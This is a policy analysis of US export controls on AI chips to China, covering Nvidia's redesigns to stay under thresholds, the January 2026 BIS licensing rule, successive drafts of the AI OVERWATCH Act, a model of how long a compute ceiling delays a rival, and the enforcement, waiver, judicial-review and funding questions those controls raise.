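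In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned that if a chip was redesigned to get around the limits, she would restrict it the next day. Nvidia's H20, which was redesigned in this way, stayed on sale until April 2025, when BIS wrote to chipmakers requiring a licence for chips with a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 GB/s, a link speed of at least 1,100 GB/s, or a combined total of at least 1,700 GB/s. Nvidia's next product for China, the RTX 6000D, had a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s.

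Each time, Nvidia cut only what the rule measured. BIS took a year to restrict the A800 and H800 and eighteen months to add the memory limits that covered the H20, and the sales were legal in the meantime. Measuring more quantities helps, but a drafter who only reacts to the last chip will always be one product behind. The alternative is to restrict new products by default, so that any delay holds up the seller's sales.

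### What the January 2026 rule allows

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security set its limits to fit chips it wanted to let through. It offered case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s, and named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The limits are just above the specifications of the MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s.

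To get this review, an exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

- the sale will not delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from chips meant for American users;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments for use in the United States;
- the buyer screens its own customers and keeps unauthorised people from using the chips remotely;
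- an independent American laboratory will test the chips before export, by sampling each batch if it wishes.

The applicant must also list remote users from China, Russia and six other places. Chips sent from a third country, or to Chinese-owned companies outside China, still face a presumption of denial.

The cap applies to each product separately. This blocks the H20 approach, because a chip made only for China has no American sales and so has a quota of zero. The cap would work better if it limited total processing power across all products, since each additional eligible chip currently brings its own quota.

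The baseline is much weaker. The cap counts American sales since the product's launch, according to *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Egan and Sanders calculate that this allows roughly 890,000 H200-equivalents. Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s by the end of 2025, and AMD had sold enough MI325Xs to equal another 97,000. If 85 per cent went to American users, American sales come to about 1.8 million, and the cap is half of that. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* gives the same figure for the cap. CNAS puts the total allowed at 2.3 million if BIS also licensed the H100 and every other chip under the limits.

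American buyers had largely moved to newer chips by early 2025, so a cap based on the previous year's sales would have been far smaller. Counting sales from launch gave China the whole allowance immediately, but it also means the allowance should hardly grow. The same formula would be much more generous for Blackwell, because American companies have bought far more computing power in that generation.

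CNAS considers the safeguards almost entirely unenforceable. A Chinese cloud company would have to screen out customers with military links and report them, even though Chinese law requires companies to assist the security services. The supply certification is also hard to believe, because the H200 uses the same TSMC process and the same scarce memory as Blackwell. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank, estimates that every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 B200s, which together would have 1.7 times the processing power of those H200s. The estimate assumes that memory makers cannot increase output at all, and it applies only to new production. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions about 700,000 H200s already in Nvidia's inventory, and selling those would not delay any B200s.

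Chris McGuire goes further, arguing that no permissive policy can be enforceable. The January rule partly supports him, because nearly all the conditions it sets after delivery depend on what a buyer inside China does. The cap and the laboratory test depend on what happens in the United States, so BIS can check them, and they are the parts worth keeping. Even so, the cap binds exporters more than it binds the government, because BIS can raise it or license sales above it.

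Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued in its announcement that controls should change with technology and that H200 sales "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The better defence, which CNAS partly concedes, is that American computing power has been growing about threefold a year, so the American lead still widens if sales to China stay fixed. That holds only if the cap stays where it is, and CNAS expects chipmakers to use the H200 decision to press for sales of more advanced chips. So far the cap has hardly mattered, and Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under licence.

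### How the AI OVERWATCH Act would define chips

The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), addressed the H20 problem by adding memory and link speed to the definition of a "covered" chip. It used the thresholds from the April 2025 letters, which were 1,400 GB/s for memory, 1,100 GB/s for links or 1,700 GB/s combined. Meeting any one of these would make a chip covered whatever its TPP, so the H20 would need a licence under the statute. The bill also covers products "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to those on the control list, which would let officials control designs that nobody has yet anticipated.

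By late January 2026 the bill had two tiers, as Lawfare described. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April, has the same structure. So does the text that Representative Brian Mast offered for the defence bill in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). BIS could license covered chips such as the H200 for China, subject to review by Congress, but it would have to refuse every licence for a "restricted" chip. A data-centre chip is restricted if it meets any of these tests:

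- a TPP of 21,000 or more;
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 21 or more;
- first marketed after 1 January 2026, with a TPP of 4,800 or more, or a lower TPP with a density above the limits that the H20 narrowly avoided.

The extra tests would catch a chip equal to half a B200, which would have a TPP of about 18,000 and a memory bandwidth of about 4,000 GB/s, under both limits in the January rule. On a die of roughly 800 square millimetres, its performance density would be about 22, so the bill would ban it. The date test would also ban it, because nobody sold it before 2026.

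The date test does more than any threshold to stop design-arounds because it removes the reward for making a new chip for China. Under it, however, BIS could approve an H200 but would have to refuse a 2027 chip a third as fast, and chipmakers would certainly complain. A seller might also present a new chip as a revision of an old one. The January rule partly addresses this by requiring exporters to explain any change in a product's specifications since launch, and a statute would benefit from a similar clause.

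The H20 approach would still partly work, because the memory and link tests apply only to the covered tier. A new chip with exactly the H20's numbers would need a licence but would not face the ban. Adding the bandwidth figures to the date test would close that gap. Both tiers also exclude chips that the maker has not designed or marketed for data centres, although Chinese workshops have refitted gaming cards for AI servers. Existing BIS rules cover the most powerful gaming cards, but BIS could change those rules.

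### Freezing the thresholds

The length of the freeze has changed between versions. The December 2025 bill barred BIS from changing the thresholds until 18 months after the administration sent Congress a national security strategy for chips. The April and June 2026 texts extended this to 24 months after a broader AI strategy. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that the Senate's version of the defence bill shortened the Blackwell ban from two years to 18 months, the figure Faisal still gave in December. Congressional leaders had not yet published the final text then.

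Those 18 months could mean two different things. In the June House text, they are a freeze on which chips count as restricted, and the ban on those chips continues until somebody acts to end it. After the freeze, BIS may redefine which chips count, but only if a majority of an interagency committee approves and the change does not harm national security. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) describes a measure that "extends" Trump's existing restrictions for 18 months, which could mean that the ban itself expires. The House wording is much better for durability.

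The House text also fixes the formulas for TPP and performance density as they stood on 1 January 2026, so BIS could not loosen the limits by changing how these are calculated. BIS could not tighten the statutory tiers during the freeze either, but it could still restrict exports by refusing licences or by adding chips to the AI-chip entries of the control list, which would place them in the covered tier.

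A fixed threshold still becomes outdated. By October 2023, the 4,800 threshold, set for data-centre chips, also covered Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, and Nvidia responded with a slower version for China. As more ordinary products pass a fixed threshold, more companies have a reason to oppose it. The exemption for chips outside data centres reduces that pressure but creates the loophole described above.

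### Renting instead of buying

None of these definitions affects a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia from a non-Chinese cloud provider. ECRA covers exports and transfers, and renting computing power does not move any chips. The Remote Access Security Act would extend BIS's authority to the use of controlled chips over a network from another country, though it would not require the agency to use that authority. The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but it is not among the three bills attached to the defence bill.

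The November 2026 rule works around the gap by regulating the sale of the chips to the data centre. BIS therefore has much less control over data centres that already have their chips than over those that still need to buy them. The rule's limit of roughly 760 H100s per data centre or linked group is also fixed, and it is already generous. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of H800 time. A customer just under the limit could supply that many hours in about five months. If training methods have since improved threefold a year, the same customer could now train a model as good as V3 in about 17 days. Using several unlinked data centres would give the customer more computing power, though not for a single large run.

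The defence bill may go further. Faisal says the AI OVERWATCH Act now contains language, backed by Senator Dave McCormick, aimed at Chinese firms' use of chips in overseas data centres. Under a narrower measure in Banks's summary, the Commerce Department would certify, before licensing less advanced chips, that the exports will not "facilitate remote access by unauthorized parties". If the only evidence is the customer's word, this certification has the same weakness as the one in the January rule. A limit on rented computing would be more useful if it covered each customer's total use across all providers and fell on a published schedule.

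### How much time a ceiling buys

The technical lifetime of a compute ceiling is the time between the leading developers reaching some capability and a developer under the ceiling reaching it too. Three numbers determine it:

- *G*, the gap: how many times more compute the leader used than the restricted developer has;
- *a*, the factor by which better algorithms cut the compute needed for that capability each year;
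- *g*, the factor by which the restricted developer's own compute grows each year, with 1 meaning no growth.

The restricted developer catches up when (*a* × *g*) multiplied by itself once for each year of waiting equals *G*, so:

Delay in years = ln *G* ÷ ln(*a* × *g*)

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level had been falling about threefold a year, with a plausible range of roughly 1.8-fold to 5-fold. Performance per chip improved about 1.5-fold a year from the H100 to the B200. The compute gap between the United States and China is harder to estimate. CNAS's figures for early 2025 put 74.4 per cent of the world's AI compute in the United States and 11.5 per cent outside both countries, which leaves about 14 per cent for China, a roughly fivefold gap. The table gives the delay in years.

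| Gap | Algorithms 2× a year, compute fixed | Algorithms 3×, compute fixed | Algorithms 3×, same number of chips but 1.5× better each year | Algorithms 3×, compute grows 3× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 2.1 |

Under middling assumptions, then, a tenfold gap gives a lead of one to two years. The last column would also apply if compute stayed fixed and algorithms improved ninefold a year, which is conceivable once AI systems do much of the research.

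The delay grows only with the logarithm of the compute gap. Doubling a tenfold gap adds about seven months if algorithms improve threefold a year and compute is fixed. A large diplomatic effort to widen the gap therefore adds little delay, but a moderate leak also does limited damage. CNAS expected Chinese factories to make 390,000 H200-equivalents in 2026, an average of two estimates that differ widely. Selling China another 890,000 that year would multiply its new supply by 3.3 and shorten the delay by at most about 1.1 years. The true loss would be smaller because China already has a stock of chips, but it would still be a large part of the delay if the delay is only one or two years.

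Holding the ceiling for longer adds more delay. Suppose the gap starts at fivefold, American compute keeps tripling each year, algorithms improve threefold a year for everyone, and Chinese compute stays fixed. The delay then starts at 1.5 years and grows by a year every year, reaching 3.5 years after two years. If Chinese compute instead doubles each year, the delay starts at 0.9 years and reaches only about 1.4 over the same period. Much of a ceiling's value therefore depends on how fast China's own chip production grows, which limits on American chips cannot determine.

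The model leaves out several things. Leading developers may keep their best methods secret, and a developer short of chips can run fewer experiments, so algorithms may improve more slowly for the restricted side. But a developer that trains on a stronger model's output needs less compute than the formula assumes. The formula also covers only training. A country with few chips can run fewer copies of an AGI system once it has trained one, so a ceiling may limit what the system does long after the ceiling has stopped delaying its development.

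If the work that a given amount of compute can do triples every year, a fixed amount will do about 5 times as much work after 18 months and 9 times as much after 24. To hold a buyer to the same capability, a cap would have to shrink by two-thirds every year. The June text of the AI OVERWATCH Act contains no cap on the number of H200s. Officials would instead certify that a sale will not harm the American advantage in total installed computing power, and larger sales will become easier to approve as that advantage grows.

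## Writing the controls into law

A well-chosen threshold does little if officials can waive it, let it expire or ignore it without being taken to court. Other parts of the statute determine whether they can. The AI OVERWATCH Act is a good example of these choices because its sponsors have redrafted it several times since December 2025.

### How the Act reached the defence bill

Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the bill within two weeks of Trump's announcement that he would allow H200 sales. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) described it as oversight like that for arms sales, covering any chip at least as capable as the H20. A January redraft added the lasting ban on the strongest chips.

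A few days before the committee voted, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill online within two days, using similar phrases and, in two cases, the same typo. Khawam notes that nobody has established who paid for the campaign, and Nvidia has not confirmed any link to it. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, endorsed a post that called the bill an assault on presidential authority. The committee passed the bill 42 to 2 on 21 January, with one member voting present.

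The sponsors present the bill as the president's policy. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) describes it as codifying security requirements from the January H200 rule. Senator Jim Banks, who introduced the Senate version in April with two other Republicans and three Democrats, uses much the same language. This makes it easier for Trump to sign a law that limits his own discretion, but it also means the law would start from a rule that allows H200 exports.

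Most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has gone through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, and a president who objects to one provision has to veto the whole bill.

In July, senators added the AI OVERWATCH Act to a package of agreed changes to the fiscal 2027 defence bill, along with the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act, which covers chip tracking. Democrats voted against opening debate the same week because of the Iran war and the bill's cost, according to *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a news item on the senator's website. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two chambers' bills in mid-October,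 when the full House had passed its version but the Senate's had only got through committee. Congressional leaders have since been negotiating a joint text, which members will probably have little chance to amend.

Chip bills can be dropped at this stage. The GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones, passed the Senate in 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final defence bill. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported the omission as a lobbying win for Nvidia, a year before Tim Scott signed off on this year's three bills. Banks says that Nvidia spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill.

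The White House had not taken a public position on the new bills when Reuters asked in November, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026). In the same report, a spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bills, called winning White House support the remaining hurdle. The defence bill lost Democratic votes in July over the war, but the war may now help the bill because, as Darrell West told Marketplace, Trump wants Congress to keep paying for it.

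Faisal, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that leaders expected to publish the text within days. Both chambers must then pass it before it goes to the president. Until the text appears, the three published versions are the best guide to it. They differ most in how Congress could stop a sale.

| | House bill, December 2025 | Senate bill, April 2026 | House text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
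| Strongest chips | Same review as other chips | BIS must refuse | BIS must refuse |
| Other covered chips | 30 days' notice to Congress | 30 days' notice | 30 days' notice |
| How Congress can block a sale | Joint resolution, fast-tracked | Ordinary legislation only | Joint resolution, no fast track |
| Existing licences | Cancelled | Cancelled | Cancelled |
| Emergency waiver | None | None | None |
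| Thresholds frozen | 18 months after a required strategy | 24 months after it | 24 months after it |
| Expiry date for the ban | No lasting ban | None | None |
| Right to sue | None | None | None |

### Ban or review

The 2026 texts require BIS to refuse every licence for a "restricted" chip, the Blackwell class and above, if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China or another country of concern. Officials cannot make exceptions for particular buyers or purposes. Because the rule covers parent companies, it also applies to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, whether or not the suspended Affiliates Rule is reinstated.

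"Covered" chips such as the H200 would instead go through a review in which BIS sends two congressional committees the application, the proposed licence and certifications, then waits 30 days, or 60 if it submits them between 10 July and 7 September. Each sale would need its own licence because BIS could not issue a "general license". That term comes mainly from the Treasury's sanctions rules, while BIS calls its own blanket permissions "license exceptions", so a careful drafter would name both.

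In the two House texts, Congress can stop a sale by enacting a joint resolution within the 30 days. Those 30 days include the president's time to sign or veto the resolution, which the Constitution sets at ten days, not counting Sundays, or up to twelve calendar days. Both chambers would therefore have to pass the resolution within about eighteen days of the notice, and sooner if they need time to override a veto.

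Mast's original bill borrowed the fast-track rules for arms sales, which prevent filibusters and let a senator force a vote when a committee fails to act on a resolution. The joint-resolution clause in the House's June text has no such rules, so 41 senators could filibuster a resolution until the deadline passed. The Senate's April bill has no joint-resolution clause. Faisal says the negotiated version gives Congress 30 days to block licences, but does not say whether it restores the fast-track rules.

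### Fifty years of arms-sale reviews

The model for this review is the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, which requires the executive to notify Congress before large arms sales. By Khawam's count, members have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval under the act, and none has blocked a sale. Congress came closest in 1986, when both chambers voted against a sale of missiles to Saudi Arabia. Ronald Reagan vetoed the resolution, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him after he had removed Stinger anti-aircraft missiles from the package.

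Congress has most of its influence earlier, through an informal practice not mentioned in the statute. The State Department shows a proposed sale to the committees in confidence, usually 20 to 40 days before the formal notice. If a chair or senior minority member places a "hold", the department generally waits until the objection is settled. Senator Robert Menendez used a hold to delay a sale of F-16 fighters to Turkey for years. It went ahead in January 2024, after Turkey approved Sweden's entry into NATO.

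Congressional holds work only while the executive respects them. In 2019 some members of Congress were holding up about $8 billion in arms sales to Saudi Arabia and its neighbours, and the Trump administration declared an emergency to push the sales through. Congress passed resolutions against them, but Trump vetoed the resolutions and the override votes failed. In February 2025 his administration bypassed a hold on another $8 billion in arms sales, this time to Israel. Members could respond only by pursuing a joint resolution.

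Congressional review of chip sales would start in a worse position than review of arms sales. BIS has no comparable habit of consulting Congress, and Khawam doubts one could develop while the executive opposes the law. Chip sales would also get less publicity, because the government publishes its notices of major arms sales, while the House text allows a joint resolution to disclose only the buyer and the quantity and type of chips in a licence.

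Arms-sale disputes, however, usually concern friendly governments, over which Congress is divided, while few members defend chip sales to China. The House, for example, passed the Remote Access Security Act by far more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto. It is unknown whether Republicans would vote the same way against a particular sale that Trump had approved.

### Does a process outlast a ban?

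Khawam argues that Congress should have used the review process for the strongest chips too. In his view, a ban reflects the threat assessment of one political moment and stays in force through inertia after the reasons for it have gone. He argues that the arms-sale law has lasted fifty years partly because it prescribes a process and leaves each outcome open. A review also lets the executive quietly drop a sale once it learns that Congress objects, whereas a ban signals distrust and invites resistance. He proposes notice and review with informal holds and no emergency waiver.

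The weakness of this argument is that it would count a procedure as lasting if it stayed on the books for decades while the sales it was meant to restrain went ahead. The arms-sale procedure has survived because presidents accept it, and they accept it because it has never legally stopped them from making a sale. Khawam concedes that his alternative needs an executive willing to treat oversight as legitimate, and that the bill's drafters probably could not assume they would have one.

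The difficulty of changing a law also matters less when the purpose is to gain time. A ban that lasts too long costs American companies sales, but Congress can repeal it. If a review lets a few hundred thousand Blackwell chips through in the years when AGI is first within reach, nobody can get them back. That difference favours a ban on the strongest chips, as long as the ban is narrow enough that few people have a reason to fight it.

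Congressional review makes more sense for the weaker chips, but the law could block sales by default instead of allowing them. Under a resolution of disapproval, Congress usually needs two-thirds of each chamber to stop a sale. If the law required a resolution of approval instead, a sale could go ahead only if both chambers voted for it, so a simple majority in either chamber could block it by doing nothing. Congress is unlikely to want a vote on every H200 licence, but it could require one once total sales to a country pass a set amount.

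### Waivers and certifications

Congress often adds a waiver to a tough law to get the president to sign it, and presidents then use the waiver routinely. After the Tiananmen killings of 1989, Congress barred the export of satellites for launch on Chinese rockets unless the president found a waiver to be in the national interest. George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton both issued waivers repeatedly, which allowed American satellites onto the Chinese rockets that caused the scandal of the late 1990s.

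None of the published versions of the AI OVERWATCH Act has a waiver. Khawam finds this defensible because he cannot imagine an emergency that would require sending advanced AI chips to China, Russia or Iran. The best reason for a waiver would be an agreement with China to limit dangerous AI development, partly in exchange for chips. A drafter could allow for that and keep the decision with Congress by giving any such agreement a fast-tracked vote.

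The bill's certifications are the closest thing it has to a waiver. Before licensing an H200, BIS would have to certify that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support China's military, intelligence or surveillance, even indirectly. No official could honestly certify that about a Chinese cloud company, because Chinese law requires it to help the security services. The requirement would therefore either act as a second ban or lead officials to sign certifications they don't believe.

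Experience suggests that officials will sign the certifications a law requires. In 2018 Congress made refuelling for the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen depend on a certification that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were working to reduce civilian deaths. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo provided it that September, despite heavy criticism of the air campaign.

The military certification may also have changed since the spring. According to a July summary from Senator Jim Banks's office, BIS would only have to certify that exports do not "violate existing end user or use controls". BIS writes those controls, so it would be certifying compliance with its own rules. It would be harder for BIS to falsely certify facts that outsiders can measure, such as the number of chips shipped.

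### When the controls end

Two of the time periods in the bill begin when the administration sends Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", a plan for keeping the American lead over China. The texts list what the strategy must cover, but they set no deadline for it and don't require anyone to approve it.

Under the bill, BIS would have to refuse every application to sell covered chips, within one business day, until 14 days after Congress receives the strategy. An administration eager to sell could send the strategy on the day the bill becomes law. Exporters could then apply two weeks later, and BIS could issue the first licences after the 30-day notice, so the freeze on H200 sales might last only about six weeks. Older licences would already have ended, but chips delivered under them would stay in China.

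The same date starts a freeze during which BIS cannot change the thresholds. Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, so with a 24-month freeze, a strategy sent after 20 January 2027 would leave the thresholds to the next president. If the 18-month ban on sales reported in July turns out to be a freeze of this kind, the decision could instead fall to Trump, whose policy prompted the bill, as long as his officials sent the strategy before late July 2027.

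If the final text instead makes the ban itself expire after 18 months, it would probably lapse in June 2028, in the middle of a presidential campaign. Congress usually finishes the defence bill in December, so supporters would have to renew the ban six months early, in the December 2027 bill, or wait for the December 2028 bill and leave a gap of about six months. A drafter who has to accept an expiry date should choose one shortly after the defence bill normally passes.

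The US Export Administration Act of 1979 had an expiry date, and Congress repeatedly failed to renew it in time. The act was not in force for most of the period from 1994 to 2018, and presidents kept the controls going by declaring a national emergency every year. That worked because those presidents wanted the controls. A chip ban with an expiry date would lapse in the same way, and a president who disliked it would have no reason to keep it going.

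### What the satellite law cost

The 1998 satellite law covered parts as well as whole satellites. Under it, exporters needed a State Department licence even to discuss technical details with British or French customers.

European manufacturers exploited this. The Franco-Italian company Thales Alenia Space sold satellites without American parts, which customers could launch on cheap Chinese rockets. The Aerospace Industries Association, the manufacturers' lobby, estimated that American companies lost $21 billion in sales from 1999 to 2009, and about 9,000 jobs a year. A government survey published in 2007 put lost foreign sales at roughly $600 million a year, less than a third of the lobby's figure. Neither estimate isolates the losses caused by the law, because the telecoms crash of the early 2000s also cut orders and European competitors were improving anyway.

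When Congress gave control over satellite exports back to the president, it undid the part of the law that had hurt trade with allies but kept a ban on exports to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism, which could be waived case by case.

This supports the design of the AI OVERWATCH Act, whose controls apply only to China and a short list of other countries. Its "trusted United States person" scheme would ease exports elsewhere by letting approved American cloud companies send chips to most of the world without a licence if they kept ownership and control of them. This would give those companies a reason to defend the law. Each company in the scheme would have to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, limit ownership by people or companies from countries of concern to 10 per cent, and undergo annual checks.

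Chipmakers would have less reason to attack the ban now than satellite makers had, since Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China. But the ban still closes off a market that Khawam values at tens of billions of dollars as new generations of chips appear, so the pressure to repeal it will probably grow.

### Who may change the terms

After the freeze, BIS could change the thresholds through a notice in the Federal Register. To do so, the Commerce Secretary would have to win the interagency vote, meet the national-security test, consult the two congressional committees at least 30 days beforehand, and update the strategy with other agencies.

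The Operating Committee for Export Policy, the interagency body that votes, includes officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments. Their vote would stop a Commerce Secretary from acting alone on a chipmaker's behalf, but all four departments answer to the president, who can tell their heads to support a change he wants.

The conditions also apply equally to tightening and loosening. A better rule would let BIS tighten controls by notice at any time but require a vote of Congress to loosen them. Congress did something close to this in 2017, when it gave itself the power to review any significant easing of sanctions on Russia. If tightening needs no vote, a careless agency could restrict ordinary products and turn their makers against the law. Requiring BIS to justify any tightening to the committees within a year would limit that risk.

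Some of the bill's critics go further and argue that Congress cannot limit the president's discretion over chip exports, because he conducts foreign policy. Khawam finds the objection weak. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and the president controls exports only under laws Congress passed. Congress has also banned some exports outright, including munitions for state sponsors of terrorism.

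### A law upheld and then ignored

A president may also leave a ban in place and not enforce it. In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business by 19 January 2025. If ByteDance did not sell, app stores and hosting companies that kept serving the app faced fines of up to $5,000 per user. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was already well advanced. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline.

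On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, then renewed the order several times. Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote to Apple, Google and other companies that they had not broken the law and that the government was giving up any claims against them. Apple and Google put TikTok back in their app stores in February. ByteDance completed a deal in January 2026, a year after the deadline, and kept just under 20 per cent of the new company.

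The law still had an effect, since ByteDance would hardly have given up control without it. But Trump decided the terms and the timing, and nobody managed to make him meet the deadlines Congress had set.

A ban on chip licences would hold up better than the TikTok ban, under which the app stayed available because officials did nothing. A chip sale that needs a licence is illegal unless officials grant one. To get Blackwell chips to China openly, BIS would have to issue a licence that the statute forbids, leaving a record that the next administration could find.

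Trump could instead promise not to prosecute unlicensed exports. Nvidia would have to trust the next president to keep that promise, because the limitation period for most violations is five years. Wilful violations carry prison terms of up to 20 years. Nvidia's shippers, banks and insurers would face some of the same risk. Apple and Google did accept such a promise over TikTok, although the potential fines ran to hundreds of billions of dollars.

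The easier way around the ban is classification. BIS decides whether a product counts as designed for data centres, and whether it is a new chip or a revision of an old one. A lenient ruling could exempt a chip without openly defying the law, and probably without the committees hearing of it. A statute should therefore require BIS to report these rulings, as well as licences, to Congress.

### Who can go to court

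ECRA exempts BIS from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on public comment and judicial review, so a company harmed by an unlawful export decision cannot take the usual route to court. The exemption applies to everything BIS does under ECRA's first part. All three versions of the AI OVERWATCH Act insert their new section into that part, so the exemption would cover the ban unless the final text provides otherwise.

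Without judicial review, a "shall deny" rule depends on officials choosing to obey it. Suppose BIS licensed a chip with a TPP of 36,000 for a Chinese buyer, although the statute bans everything at 21,000 or above. A judge could compare the two numbers in minutes, but the case might never reach court. A plaintiff could still argue that the agency had acted entirely outside its powers, a claim that survives even where Congress has excluded ordinary review, but the Supreme Court described that route in 2025 as "essentially a Hail Mary pass".

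The plaintiff would also need standing, meaning a concrete injury of its own that a court could remedy. Members of Congress rarely have it, because the Supreme Court held in 1997 that a general loss of political power does not give a few legislators standing. Ordinary citizens worried about Chinese AI do not have it either. An American AI company might, if it could show that the licensed sales would supply a direct competitor or delay its own chip order. Even that company could not easily challenge a decision not to prosecute, because courts almost always leave that decision to the executive.

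The exclusion from judicial review also protects strict controls. Courts can review the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and in 2021 the phone maker Xiaomi persuaded a federal judge to block its listing. The Pentagon then removed the company. If courts could review every chip rule, Nvidia could challenge each new threshold, and an administration friendly to Nvidia might settle on the company's terms.

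Congress could open the courts in one direction only. A clause along these lines would be enough:

- the exclusion of judicial review does not apply to a licence issued in breach of the mandatory denial;
- an American company may challenge such a licence if it competes with the buyer or is waiting for an order of similar chips;
- the case goes directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, on a short timetable, with confidential records under seal;
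- the licence has no effect until the court rules;
- refusals and tighter thresholds stay outside the courts' reach.

The clause would not guarantee a plaintiff, because Congress cannot give standing to a company that has suffered no real injury, and an AI developer that depends on Nvidia for its own chips may not want to sue over Nvidia's sales. The clause would also work far better for a ban than for a review, because judges can determine whether a chip exceeds a TPP of 21,000 but would defer to the executive on whether a sale harms national security. A drafter who wants the courts to help enforce the control should therefore define as much of it as possible with numerical limits.

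The chair or senior minority member of a congressional committee can demand licensing records that are closed to the public. Elizabeth Warren used a statutory power of this kind in July 2026. *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026), an announcement from the Senate Banking Committee's Democrats, accuses the administration of failing to enforce controls on AI chips. The power lets the minority party learn what BIS has done, but not reverse it.

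### Who pays for enforcement

The AI OVERWATCH Act would add a lot of work for BIS. For every covered sale, the agency would have to write certifications, analyses and a technical assessment of the effect on American AI leadership. It would have 90 days to consult the public and issue rules for trusted companies, and would then have to approve and monitor those companies. The Senate's April bill authorises no money for any of this, and BIS had a budget of about $191 million in fiscal 2025 for its work on all controlled products.

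The defence bill authorises spending but does not supply the money, which comes from separate appropriations bills. BIS gets its funding from the one that covers the Commerce Department. The armed services and foreign affairs committees can therefore give BIS duties that the appropriators never fund. An administration that wanted the law to fail could request a small budget for BIS and then blame the failure on a backlog.

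Funding BIS by charging exporters would avoid the annual budget fight, but ECRA forbids fees for licence applications. Congress could lift that ban, or charge cloud companies for their trusted status, which is valuable to them. Funding BIS from the 25 per cent tariff that the administration collects on chips bound for China would be a mistake, because the agency's budget would then grow with the sales it is supposed to limit.

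Congress could also use an appropriations bill to bar BIS from spending any funds on issuing licences for restricted chips. Officials who knowingly spend money against such a clause commit a crime under the Antideficiency Act, although prosecutors have never brought a case under it. Congress has used a similar clause, the Wolf Amendment, to restrict NASA's cooperation with China every year since 2011. Because Congress must renew a spending clause each year, chipmakers get regular chances to lobby for its removal, so it is a useful addition to a permanent ban but a poor replacement for one.

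## Binding the Netherlands, Japan and Korea

A ban on American chips slows China less if China can make its own. How fast China's computing power grows depends heavily on chipmaking machines and memory from three American allies, whose governments write their own export rules and have their own companies to protect.

### What each country holds

The Dutch government has never licensed the export of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines to China. Chinese factories therefore make their best chips, including Huawei's, with deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. ASML sells most of these machines too, and they depend on lenses from the German company Zeiss.

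Nikon of Japan is the only other large seller of immersion machines. Tokyo Electron leads the market for equipment that coats wafers with light-sensitive chemicals and develops the pattern afterwards. It also sells etching and deposition tools that compete with those of the American companies Lam Research and Applied Materials, so a Chinese factory that cannot buy from them may be able to buy from Tokyo Electron.

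South Korea's strength is memory, and Korean firms also build some of the machines that stack HBM. Samsung and SK Hynix make ordinary memory at large plants in China, Samsung in Xi'an and SK Hynix in Wuxi and Dalian. By most estimates, Xi'an makes over a third of Samsung's flash memory and Wuxi a similar share of SK Hynix's DRAM, the type used as working memory.

| | Main products | What the rules restrict | What can still reach China |
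|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | Extreme ultraviolet machines; immersion machines need a Dutch licence | Older immersion machines, if licensed; servicing |
| Japan | Coating, etching, deposition and lithography tools | 23 types of equipment have needed a Japanese licence since July 2023 | Older lithography machines and many other tools; servicing |
| South Korea | HBM and other memory | An American rule restricts HBM | Ordinary memory; equipment for Korean-owned plants, with American approval |

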